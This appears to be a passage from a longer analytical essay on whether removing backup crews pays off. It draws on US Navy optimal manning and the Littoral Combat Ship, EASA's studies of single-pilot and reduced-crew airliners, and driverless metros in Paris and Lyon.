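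Navy officials blamed the extra maintenance on crew cuts, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not separate their effects, so the table does not prove that smaller crews caused it. Deployments did get longer. Carrier groups averaged 6.4 months away in 2008–2011, and three groups spent 9 months away in 2015. But to cancel the savings that remained in 2015, the crew cuts would have to account for only about 6% of the extra maintenance on destroyers, compared with 73% on amphibious assault ships. The Navy was therefore probably losing money on its smaller destroyer crews by 2015, but the figures don't show whether it was also losing money on the amphibious ships.

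Sailors inspect, clean and lubricate equipment, so a smaller crew may not have time to fix small defects before they become shipyard jobs. An owner who applies the simple rule for valuing a backup crew should therefore first subtract the value of this everyday work from the crew's cost.

The damage from smaller crews was slow to show. In 2010 GAO found no clear trend in serious accidents or in the Navy's inspections of cruisers and destroyers. Inspectors had judged one ship in 59 unfit for sustained combat in 2003–2007 and six in 26 over the next two years, numbers GAO considered too small to establish a trend. Crews also said they could no longer prepare for an inspection alone and borrowed sailors from other ships and from shore, so inspectors saw ships that a larger crew had cleaned and repaired. The Navy concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed readiness.

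### Working hours and missing skills

A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, when the Navy's plans allowed for 81. They had about eight and a half hours a day left for sleep and everything else. Productive work took up 90 of the hours on duty, against a standard of 70. Richard Spencer, then secretary of the Navy, objected that the hours were self-reported and might have included meals, according to *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017). That is a fair criticism of the exact number, but the Navy reassessed its working week in 2018, and the updated factors raised the crew a destroyer needed by 32 people, about 10%.

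Raising a ship's crew requirement does not ensure that the Navy fills the added positions. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (September 2024), an audit of maintenance by sailors, reports that in November 2023 the Navy had 70,705 enlisted sailors aboard the ships counted, 16% fewer than the 84,379 it required. Of the executive officers surveyed, who are second in command of their ships, 63% said that their crew numbers made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult. The total maintenance backlog fell that year, but the part that limited ships' missions grew by about 8%.

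Even a full crew may lack a particular skill. In 2017 the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* had separate collisions that killed 17 sailors in all. The *Fitzgerald* had gone without quartermasters, the sailors who specialise in navigation, for some time. On the *McCain*, sailors borrowed from other ships were steering without any training on that ship's system, according to Military Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021). The ship's headcount included these sailors despite their lack of training.

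Optimal manning alone does not explain these deaths, since the Navy had partly reversed it by then. Both destroyers were also based in Japan, where the Navy's ships had no dedicated training periods in their schedules. Pendleton testified that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired by June 2017.

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small, fast warship for coastal waters, around a small crew, whereas optimal manning cut crews on existing ships. The Navy wanted a core crew of 15 to 50 to run the ship, and separate teams to operate interchangeable equipment for jobs such as finding mines. It settled on a core crew of 40, made up of 32 sailors and eight officers. Contractors ashore would do much of the maintenance.

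In 2013, after adding 20 bunks, the Navy sent the first ship, USS *Freedom*, to Singapore to test the idea. MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* quotes an explanation that some automation meant to remove work had not operated as expected on *Freedom*, and that the Navy had fixed part of it on later ships. A Navy review in early 2012 had already raised concerns about crewing, according to a U.S. House hearing.

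StrategyPage's *LCS Gets A Bigger Crew And Lots Of Tweaks* (2014) reported that the Navy added ten people to the core crew around the start of 2014. By 2021 an LCS on deployment carried 94 people, with 70 in the core crew and 24 for its helicopter, according to a report quoted by the critical blog Navy Matters (2021). The 70 included the mine-hunting team, so comparing totals is fairer than comparing that figure with the original core of 40. The blog puts the planned total at 60 to 70, which makes the 2021 total at least a third higher. Each ship also has two crews that take turns, so every extra core position adds two sailors to the payroll.

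Defense News' *High operating costs cloud the future of littoral combat ships* (2021) reports that the Navy's top officer blamed the original concept, with its minimal crew and reliance on contractors, for driving up costs. For an owner planning a cargo ship with repair teams in port, this is a warning that those teams could be expensive. It is weaker evidence about automation in general, because the LCS also had faulty engines and other design problems that any crew would have struggled with.

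### Why damage control needs more people

On a routine passage, a crew covers a few watch positions around the clock and keeps up with maintenance. After a fire or a missile hit, the same people have many more jobs to do at once. One team takes a hose to the fire while others cool the walls of neighbouring compartments to stop it spreading. The crew also has to cut the electricity, pump out the water, brace weakened walls and treat the wounded, while still steering the ship and perhaps fighting. Firefighters in breathing apparatus run out of air, so each team needs another to relieve it.

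When a hit starts a fire on a hypothetical ship with a crew of 40, twelve people run the ship and its weapons, eight fight the fire, eight wait to relieve them, six cool the surrounding walls, four handle pumps and electricity, and two treat casualties, leaving nobody in reserve. If the hit injures eight people, the ship can lose all its relief firefighters, and the fire crew then has to stop when its air runs out. A crew of 40 may be large enough for ten years of daily work but too small to handle that fire.

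Fixed sprinklers and remote-controlled valves reduce the number of sailors needed to fight a fire, but the hit that starts the fire may also cut the pipes and cables they depend on, which is a common-cause failure. People carrying portable pumps can work around some of the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)/Frigate Program* (2017) listed the ship's ability to withstand battle damage among the concerns about it, although that ability depends on the hull and equipment as well as the crew.

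### The return of celestial navigation

The Navy also gave up a manual skill, celestial navigation, and later brought part of it back. To navigate this way, an officer measures the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and works out the ship's position from printed tables. Satellite positioning made the skill seem obsolete. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's training programme for university students dropped it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) dates the end of the Academy's full class to the late 1990s.

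The US Naval Academy resumed classroom teaching of celestial navigation in the summer of 2015. Press reports gave the threat of cyber attacks as the reason. Arneson, writing for the Academy, thought ordinary causes such as electrical faults and satellite malfunctions were more likely to leave a ship unable to determine its position. A sextant can serve as a backup in either case because it needs neither electricity nor satellites.

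The restored celestial navigation training took only three hours of an existing navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. Arneson gives no cost in dollars, but for a class of about a thousand students the training comes to about 3,000 student-hours a year. Nearly 600 students also encountered the subject on summer training cruises. The Navy had already restored training for ships' navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, and was extending it to enlisted sailors.

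Three hours is enough to teach an officer how the method works, but hardly enough to prepare them to use it on a moving deck years later. Even a competent navigator can fix a position only to within about 1.5 miles, according to Defense One (2015). That is accurate enough in mid-ocean, but in a strait with a shoal 3 nautical miles away, as in the jamming example, an error of that size would use up almost half the margin. Radar and landmarks would be far more useful there.

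The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, helped the Navy rebuild the course. If every school had dropped the subject in the same decade, the Navy would have had to find retired navigators or start from textbooks.

### Ships with no room for people

A ship for 40 people still needs bunks, a galley, fresh water, passageways and escape routes. A small-crew ship therefore keeps much of what people need but has no spare crew. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, tried removing all these facilities with the USX-1 *Defiant*, a 180-foot, 240-tonne vessel with no provision for anyone on board.

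DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* (2025) sets out the case for a ship designed to carry no crew. The hull can be as narrow as its largest piece of machinery allows. Its simple shape should make it quick to build, and yards that normally work on yachts and tugs could maintain it. DARPA also expects the design to handle heavy seas better and to be harder for an enemy to find or tamper with. No crew dies if the ship sinks, so a commander can send it where sending sailors would be reckless. Because the ship is cheap and has nobody aboard, a failure also does less harm, which weakens the case for any backup crew.

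*Defiant* is meant to run for up to a year without human intervention, which DARPA says makes reliability the new hardest problem. In September 2025 the vessel sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to California in five days, then about 1,000 more later that month. It docked and left harbour several times under its own control. It also received water through a refuelling hose with nobody on board, although this method needs a crew on the supply ship. Engineers spent the winter improving its reliability, and by 27 March 2026 it was in final acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery software.

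Those passages show that the ship can cross open water by itself, but they are too short to show that its machinery can last a year without a mechanic. DARPA says it intends to demonstrate lower costs, but the LCS also looked cheap to run at the same stage.

### Combat and civilian work

A civilian operator needs a smaller reserve of crew than a warship does. Nobody is trying to hit a cargo ship or ferry again while its crew fights a fire, it has no weapons to operate during the emergency, and the crew can abandon it if they have to. The argument that a vessel can be sacrificed is also a military one. A navy may accept losing a cheap uncrewed ship to carry out a mission, whereas a tanker owner has to think about the cargo and the coast.

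A bank that automates loan decisions could make the same mistakes in counting work, since they have nothing to do with combat. It might time only the decisions and forget that the same staff correct customer records and train recruits. It might also assume, without checking, that the remaining staff will work faster, because its budget depends on it. To find out whether the cuts saved money, the bank would have to track repair, contractor and wage bills for several years, and test the staff without help from another branch.

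An organisation that cuts its crews may be unable to restore them quickly. The Navy was nearly 25,000 enlisted sailors below its target in January 2024, more than a decade after it began restoring crews. New recruits would not have filled the gap at once, because the experienced sailors who had to train them were already short of time for their own work.

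## Airliners with one pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. An airliner can't stop while someone deals with a problem, as a cargo ship can in mid-ocean, so whoever or whatever takes over has to keep it flying until it lands. The flight still needs a backup on a long cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying and a second pilot can look like an expensive one.

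### The two proposals

Aircraft manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the rules for flying them, with two ideas for large airliners. In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), both pilots work during take-off, climb, approach and landing, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other rests or sleeps. In *single-pilot operations*, the cockpit has only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA says single-pilot operations might be allowed "at a later stage".

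Airlines now put extra pilots on their longest flights so that each pilot can rest. Two pilots might be enough if one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone for two to two and a half hours at a time.

Airline pilots already fly alone at times, under a practice called controlled rest. A tired pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking the controls. Manufacturers can fairly describe eMCO as an extension of this practice, but it would make sleep a planned part of the flight rather than an occasional remedy for tiredness, and would allow almost three times as much of it.

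### What an airline would save

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) reviewed an airline's costs by category, from fuel to airport charges. They expect eMCO to bring no financial benefit under present rules. Limits on pilots' working hours determine how many pilots a long flight needs, and Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits for eMCO. Without that change, an airline would pay for new equipment, procedures and training and still need the extra pilot.

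An invented example shows how much a change in the limits might save. Suppose a pilot costs 250,000 a year and flies 800 hours, and an aircraft spends 4,800 hours a year on routes that need a third pilot. The airline then needs six pilots per aircraft to fill the third position, which costs 1.5 million a year. On a 12-hour flight, the third pilot costs 3,750, or 12.50 for each of 300 passengers.

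The simple rule for valuing a backup crew compares the saving from removing it with the expected loss from extra crashes. If a crash would cost 1.5 billion (300 lives at 4 million each, plus the aircraft), the two are equal when the smaller crew causes one extra crash a year for every 1,000 aircraft. An industry with 1,000 such aircraft could therefore lose one more airliner and 300 more people every year and still break even. EASA doesn't allow this trade. It requires at least the safety of today's two-pilot flights, so the saving can't be considered until a proposal has met that standard.

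### Asleep in the cockpit

EASA commissioned research from the Dutch and German national aerospace centres and the consultancy Deep Blue. They delivered their final reports in June 2025. The main question was whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments, with 10 and 18 pilots.

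The smaller experiment dealt with fatigue, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, planned to have ten crews visit their Airbus A320 simulator twice but recruited only five, for one visit each. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m. the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit and the captain flew on alone.

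Two of the crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours. For the other three, air traffic control announced 67 minutes into the rest that the destination airport had closed, which meant waking the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The first two crews had the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after their rest ended.

| Average minutes after the fire warning | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
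|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent actions took almost the same time in both groups. Clearing the warning, shown in the last row, is not urgent, and most of the gap there comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes. Sleep inertia therefore did not visibly slow these crews, but the test was mild. The two woken pilots with usable recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average, and both woke from the lightest stage of sleep. They also had almost four minutes to wake up fully before the fire started. Even so, one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

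Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. They were not allowed coffee or food, which would normally have helped. Some moved about less and called the cabin less often to avoid waking their colleague. They also hesitated to end the rest period after the airport closed, although they quickly recognised that the procedure required it.

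### Deciding alone

In the larger experiment, nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, studied workload and decisions rather than sleep, so the "resting" pilot waited elsewhere in the building and returned two or three minutes after being called. To represent sleep inertia, the procedure barred that pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call.

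In one scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely airport for a diversion. In the other, on a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated and a second lost fluid just as the resting pilot came back. The flying pilot had to work through both emergency checklists without help. The researchers filmed the crews and asked them to rate their workload and their awareness of the situation.

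The medical scenario was not especially demanding. Before the second pilot was back on duty, the flying pilots' median rating for mental demand was 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The hydraulic failures could produce a high workload, though Zon and Roelen note that workload varied widely between crews.

Decisions caused more trouble. In the medical scenario, six of the nine flying pilots called their colleague only once they thought a diversion was necessary, and those who called earlier had an easier time. One flying pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and the crew corrected the mistake after the other pilot returned. But a returning pilot may also make mistakes for lack of information. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon because he had missed the closure notice that arrived while he was away.

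Five of the nine resting pilots broke the 15-minute rule in that scenario, for example by entering data or helping to choose an airport. Two were back at work within three minutes of the call. They had not been asleep, so they had little reason to wait, but several pilots said that a fixed wait would be unrealistic in a real emergency, particularly for a captain. Airlines also cannot let pilots decide when they are fit to work, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

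No crew flew these scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment can show how decisions went wrong with one pilot away, but not how much more often they went wrong than with both pilots present.

### If the flying pilot collapses

Sudden and complete incapacitation is rare. Zon and Roelen put its probability on the order of one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65, presumably per flight hour. At that rate, an airline with 100 long-haul aircraft, each with only one pilot at the controls for 2,000 hours a year, would have one such incapacitation about every five years.

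Partial incapacitation, such as confusion or severe drowsiness, seems to be far more common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite the project's survey, in which pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. For the same airline, that would mean about 400 cases a year. The survey did not define the term, many of the cases were probably ordinary tiredness, and pilots worried about flying alone may have been more likely to reply. Even at a tenth of that rate, the airline would have 40 cases a year, and a pilot flying alone would have no colleague in the cockpit to notice.

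American accident data suggest how much a second pilot adds to safety. Scheduled airline flights had 51 recorded pilot incapacitations between 1980 and 1989, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. Charter and similar flights had another 32, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. This comparison overstates the case against today's proposals, because the charter aircraft lacked the automation that manufacturers now plan, and a solo pilot who fainted and recovered might never have entered the accident records.

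The project's figures can be used to estimate the delay before someone takes over. In a 1971 study that simulated incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and the A350 procedure allowed 15 minutes for it.

| Minutes after the flying pilot becomes incapacitated | Both pilots in the cockpit | One asleep, with an electronic monitor | One asleep, with cabin crew checking every 15 minutes |
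|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 1.5 on average | 1.5 if the monitor matches a colleague | Up to 15 |
| Relief pilot recovers from sleep | No delay | 15 to 35 more | 15 to 35 more |
| A fit pilot is in control | About 1.5 | About 17 to 37 | Up to 30 to 50 |

No monitoring device can yet detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a second pilot would. Eye trackers may fail in poor light or when a pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to agree to wear electrodes. A button that the pilot has to press at intervals, like the vigilance devices on trains, could raise false alarms or interrupt other tasks. A flight attendant would notice an unconscious pilot but might miss a confused one, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

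The aircraft would probably come to no harm during the delay if the cruise was quiet. In February 2024 the first officer of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. Spanish investigators found that the autopilot flew the aircraft for about ten minutes before the captain got back through the locked door, took over and diverted to Madrid. The automation kept the aircraft stable, but a pilot had to recognise the emergency and decide where to land. That captain was awake and a short walk away, whereas an eMCO captain might have been asleep.

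The delay matters much more if something else goes wrong at the same time. Loss of cabin pressure is the worst case because this one failure can disable both pilots. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The researchers assume an eMCO aircraft would start an emergency descent by itself, which would help both pilots even if neither reached a mask.

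A more ordinary problem is that a pilot flying alone can't leave the seat. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, about as long as each pilot would spend alone at the controls. A pilot who couldn't wait would in effect be incapacitated while the resting pilot was still waking up.

### Cross-checking

Airliners normally have two pilots, who check each other's work. If one enters the wrong altitude or picks an unsuitable airport, the other may notice. A pilot flying alone can only check their own work, and whatever caused a mistake may also keep them from noticing it.

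Software can take over part of the second pilot's work. It could compare an entered altitude with the one air traffic control sent by data link, or calculate whether a damaged aircraft can stop on a given runway. It can't yet judge whether a sick passenger justifies diverting to an airport with bad weather. After an engine failure, a lone pilot has to work out which engine has failed and what to do, with nobody to confirm the answer.

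Two pilots are not fully independent checks on each other. If a false satellite signal makes the navigation system show the wrong position, both pilots see the same error. A second pilot therefore offers more protection against slips and bad decisions than against false instrument readings. Even so, almost all the pilots in the A350 experiment worried about losing the cross-check, and the project did not find a technical or procedural replacement for it.

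### What EASA concluded

EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety between extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) and current two-crew operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The finding is based on current cockpit design and holds "within the limits of the research". The agency's five areas of concern were incapacitation monitoring, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs.

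Supporters of a new arrangement have to prove that it is as safe as the old one. If they can't, the old rule stands, even if the new arrangement would in fact have been safe. EASA therefore did not need to show that eMCO is unsafe, which would have required evidence that it causes more accidents, or at least more dangerous errors, than flying with two pilots at the controls.

Small experiments could hardly have provided that proof. Even if all nine crews had handled an emergency perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that crews fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The A320 results have the same limit, so the similar reaction times after waking do not show that sleep inertia is harmless.

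Manufacturers also gave the researchers few details about their planned systems. Zon and Roelen repeatedly say that they could not estimate how well these systems would support the crew. Tests that fail in current cockpits might succeed in one with better systems.

The project found a lack of data, but it also concluded that crews would probably detect incapacitation later under eMCO and that existing automation does not adequately replace the second pilot when systems fail. These are reasons to think that eMCO in today's cockpits would be less safe, although nobody has measured by how much.

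### One pilot for the whole flight

Small aircraft already fly commercially with one pilot, and some business jets are certified for it. Regulators accept this partly because few people are on board. A large airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many, so the same failure would kill far more people.

With only one pilot for the whole flight, there is no sleeping colleague who could eventually take over. That pilot is also alone near the ground, where a collapse can cause a crash almost at once. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft would have to detect the collapse virtually instantly and then fly itself, which could mean abandoning the take-off or choosing an airport and landing there. Some small aircraft can already land automatically after a passenger presses a button. This is the nearest thing an aircraft has to a planned stop, but landing a large airliner this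 way in busy airspace is harder.

An aircraft that could do all this would hardly need its pilot on an ordinary day. The pilot would mostly monitor it, perhaps losing some manual flying skill, and would make decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen. Bainbridge thought this was the job people were worst placed to do after hours of watching a machine.

The researchers describe several replacements for the second pilot. An airline could train a flight attendant or another employee as a reserve pilot, but it would have to put one on every flight and keep that person in practice. Automation could take over the second pilot's duties. Or a pilot on the ground could help over a radio link, which raises the same questions about security and reliability as the link to a crewless ship. The airline would save money only if each ground pilot supervised several flights, and that pilot might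 be bored for hours and then have to handle two emergencies at once.

### Manufacturers, airlines and unions

Manufacturers stand to sell new aircraft if they can offer airlines lower crew costs. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that better systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise a 2022 presentation in which Airbus set out its aims for eMCO: to manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, help the pilot with system failures and allow a safe toilet break. These aims cover most of the hazards that worried EASA, but they are not evidence that the systems work.

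Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, and their members would be the ones alone at the controls at night. The Air Line Pilots Association titled its 2019 white paper *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. Unions also have reason to see eMCO as a first step toward single-pilot flights, since manufacturers have said it could lead to them.

Some of the unions' objections were good ones. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records that Juan Carlos Lozano of the international pilots' federation asked how the researchers could judge the risk of incapacitation without simulating it. Jan-Philipp Buch, one of the researchers, replied that the simulator scenarios could serve only as examples because there would be too few runs for statistics. Lozano also pointed out that the pilot left alone might be a first officer with the minimum experience, and asked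 the team to test that case. Buch said they would try. In the later A350 experiment, the least experienced flying pilot had 3,200 flight hours, and in the A320 experiment the captain always flew, so neither tested the case Lozano had raised.

People whose organisations might gain from smaller crews also raised doubts. Rui Pombal, representing the airlines' association IATA, warned that a pilot woken in an emergency might need around 35 minutes to think clearly. Ney Ricardo Moscati of the manufacturer Embraer said sleeping on command could be difficult. In the A320 simulator, the resting pilots took only 14 minutes on average to fall asleep, but they had been up since the middle of the night.

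EASA restricted what the project said in public because the subject had become so sensitive. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) says that in September 2023 the agency asked the team to stop updating and promoting its own website, and later decided that the team should not take part in public events. Using one official channel avoids contradictory statements, but it also meant that the researchers could do little to answer growing criticism.

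Press coverage did not always distinguish between the two proposals. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reported the conclusion as a comparison between "one-pilot crew operations" and two-crew operations, but EASA's page refers to eMCO, in which two pilots are on board.

### New equipment in two-pilot cockpits

In its 2025 safety plan, EASA redirected its rule-making towards advanced cockpit technology for flights that keep both pilots. The agency says a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and detects incapacitation might eventually allow new ways of operating. It would need a solution to security threats, and manufacturers would first have to show its safety benefit with data from normal two-pilot flights.

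If airlines introduce incapacitation monitors before they remove the second pilot, a monitor that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm, and the airline can compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed. Airlines could also adopt equipment that makes two-pilot flights safer without ever reducing the crew.

Drowsiness is common, so data on it should accumulate quickly, but sudden collapses are much rarer. At one per million flight hours, an airline flying 500,000 hours a year would see about five in a decade, too few to show that a monitor catches nearly all of them.

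## Driverless metros

A metro train whose controls fail can brake and wait on the track, so it doesn't need anyone on board to keep it safe for the next few minutes. Cities have relied on this for more than forty years. Powell (2016) counts the Port Island Line in Kobe, Japan, which opened in 1981, as the first passenger metro with no staff on its trains. Vancouver's SkyTrain followed in 1985.

These lines also provide the best evidence that removing a crew can make a service more resilient. A driver can rescue a train when its equipment fails, but the line stops if too few drivers come to work. The simple rule for valuing a backup crew leaves out the cost of such a stoppage. Where strikes are more common than serious breakdowns, that cost may well outweigh the losses the crew prevents.

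### What the control system does

Engineers grade metro automation from 0 to 4. RATP, which operates the Paris metro, explains the higher grades in its 2025 booklet *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique*. At grade 2, the train drives itself, while a driver works the doors, lets the train depart, watches the track and deals with anything unexpected. At grade 3, an attendant who is not a driver handles the doors and any problems. Grade 4 is *unattended train operation*, in which nobody works on board and a control centre supervises the trains.

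Almost all the Paris lines that still have drivers are at grade 2, so for much of the journey those drivers are already a backup crew.

*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, lists what the system must do at grade 4: set the route, keep trains apart, control speed and braking, watch for people and obstacles, and work the doors. A train may leave a platform only after the system has confirmed that the doors are locked, no emergency alarm is active and no obstacle is in the way. If a train has stopped between stations and can't confirm within a set time that it is safe to move, staff treat it as failed and start the recovery. A train that lacks information therefore stops or stays where it is. The rails guide it while it brakes, and the signalling keeps the next train away.

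If a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, the regulator wants controllers to bring the train to the next suitable stopping point, where help can reach it, rather than leave it waiting in a tunnel. If passengers force a door open, the train must stop at once and the system must cut the electricity, because people may be about to climb down onto the track.

### The jobs that remain

Some events still need a person's decision. After an obstacle detector stops a train, or a train's doors repeatedly fail to close, an authorised person must record the suspected cause, confirm that it no longer exists and declare the train safe to continue. Controllers also talk to passengers over a voice link, which must reach every carriage and keep working when the trains lose power.

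Other staff have to go to the train. Once the passengers are off, the regulator allows an employee to drive it slowly from a console on board, or a controller to drive it remotely if they have a clear view of the track. Otherwise, a recovery train can move it. The first two methods rely on people who may rarely drive manually, the same problem Bainbridge described in plant operators.

Removing drivers also changes the controllers' job. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from a European railway research programme, warns that supervising automatic trains exposes people to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation, controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing traffic system. An operator that removes drivers may therefore need more controllers, at least until it replaces the software.

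### Paris on a strike day

More than 10,000 RATP employees stopped work on 18 September 2025, according to Sortir à Paris' *Strike on October 2, 2025* (2025). The day before, RATP's *Cross-sector industrial action* (2025) forecast the service on each line, including lines 1, 4 and 14, which have no drivers.

| Metro line | Forecast for 18 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 14 | Normal service |
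| 7 and 9 | One train in three, peak hours only |
| 10 and 13 | One train in four, peak hours only |
| 3 and 5 | One train in five on part of the line, peak hours only |
| 12 | One train in two on part of the line, peak hours only |

The other lines with drivers also had large cuts. Rush-hour service was better than RATP had expected, TribLive reported on the day, but outside those hours traffic largely stopped except on the three driverless lines. These include the city's two busiest lines, line 14 and line 1, which carried nearly 820,000 and 750,000 passengers respectively on a weekday that autumn, according to a count published by RATP (2026). Trains on the driverless lines ran normally, but RATP planned to close ten stations for the whole day, including Bastille and Concorde on line 1.

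Line 4 allows a comparison over time, since RATP finished automating it in 2023. It still had drivers during the pension strike of 2019–2020. Franceinfo's *Grève à la RATP* (2020) listed it among seven lines that would run only from 1 p.m. to 5.30 p.m. on Saturday 4 January, while lines 1 and 14 ran normally. The two strikes differed in length and support, but in both, the lines with drivers lost most of their service. Line 4 was among those lines only in the earlier strike, before it was automated.

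Strikes can close automatic metro lines in Lyon, whereas Sortir à Paris wrote that they "cannot" affect those in Paris. Lyon Mag's *Lyon : aucun métro ne circulera ce jeudi* (2026) reported that all four of Lyon's metro lines would stay closed on 5 November 2026. RATP, whose subsidiary runs the four lines, lists two of them as fully automatic. A few days earlier, strike notices from only part of the metro staff had threatened to stop the same four lines on a Sunday evening, but the company and the staff reached an agreement in time, according to Lyon Capitale's *Lyon : la grève TCL de ce dimanche soir finalement suspendue*.

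Neither report identifies the strikers' jobs, but a driverless line still needs controllers. Automation makes the service depend on fewer people, so each of them can do more to stop it. Paris shows that a driverless line can run through a large strike, as long as enough of the remaining staff come to work.

### Is a driverless line more reliable on ordinary days?

Comparisons of unattended metros go back at least to a 2015 study by Cohen and colleagues at Imperial College London. According to Community of Metros, a benchmarking group of metro operators, the researchers divided the number of operational staff by the number of stations and trains in service, so that a long or busy line would not look overstaffed because of its size. They also found that some lines able to run unattended still carried an attendant on every train, for example to help passengers. A comparison of "automatic" and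 "conventional" lines may therefore include staffed trains in both groups.

More recent operator data exist but are hard to check. Community of Metros' *Research* describes a study of automation, including staffing and emergencies, based on a questionnaire, interviews and a workshop in Madrid in March 2025. The group's members sign a confidentiality agreement and release only anonymised results, according to Imperial College London's *Metro Benchmarking at the Transport Strategy Centre*. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a good result comes from a new line with new equipment.

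Paris publishes punctuality figures for each line. RATP explains that "punctuality" at peak hours measures the distance trains cover against a target based on how often they should run. *Les résultats de ponctualité des lignes / axes RATP et Transilien SNCF* (2026), a bulletin from the regional transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités, gives the results for January to April 2026.

| Metro line | Drivers | Peak-hour punctuality | Contract target |
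|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 4 | No | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 | No | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 5 | Yes | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| 9 | Yes | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| 6 | Yes | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| 13 | Yes | 87.1% | 92.0% |

The three driverless lines averaged 100% for punctuality, and the 11 with drivers averaged 94.2% (the authority combines two short branch lines with their parent lines). But lines 5 and 9, which have drivers, also reached 100%, so a metro can be punctual without removing them. Line 9 had gained 11 percentage points between December and January while keeping its drivers.

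Some of the 100% scores may also hide differences. Line 5 scored 98.6% in January and 100% in each of the next three months, yet its total for the four months is 100%. That is possible only if it ran more than the target in some months and the authority capped the monthly scores. In 2024, when the published figures were not capped, lines 1 and 5 each scored 101.0% and line 14 scored 101.8%, according to Sortir à Paris' *Will the Paris metro be more punctual in 2024?*.

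RATP's strongest figure comes from Line 1, which is more than a century old. RATP says the line's regularity rose from 79% to 98% when automation replaced the drivers. Comparing the line with itself removes differences in route and tunnels, but the conversion also added new control equipment and platform doors. The booklet promotes RATP's services and gives no year for either percentage.

The platform doors alone could explain part of the improvement, and an operator could install them and still keep its drivers. Barron, Canavan and colleagues (2018), in *Operational Impacts of Platform Doors in Metros*, found that platform doors lengthen station stops but improve service overall, largely because their safety benefits also prevent delays. Community of Metros reports that, on average, one person enters the track area for every million passenger journeys. At that rate, a line as busy as line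 14 would have about four such incidents in a working week without doors.

### What an operator might save

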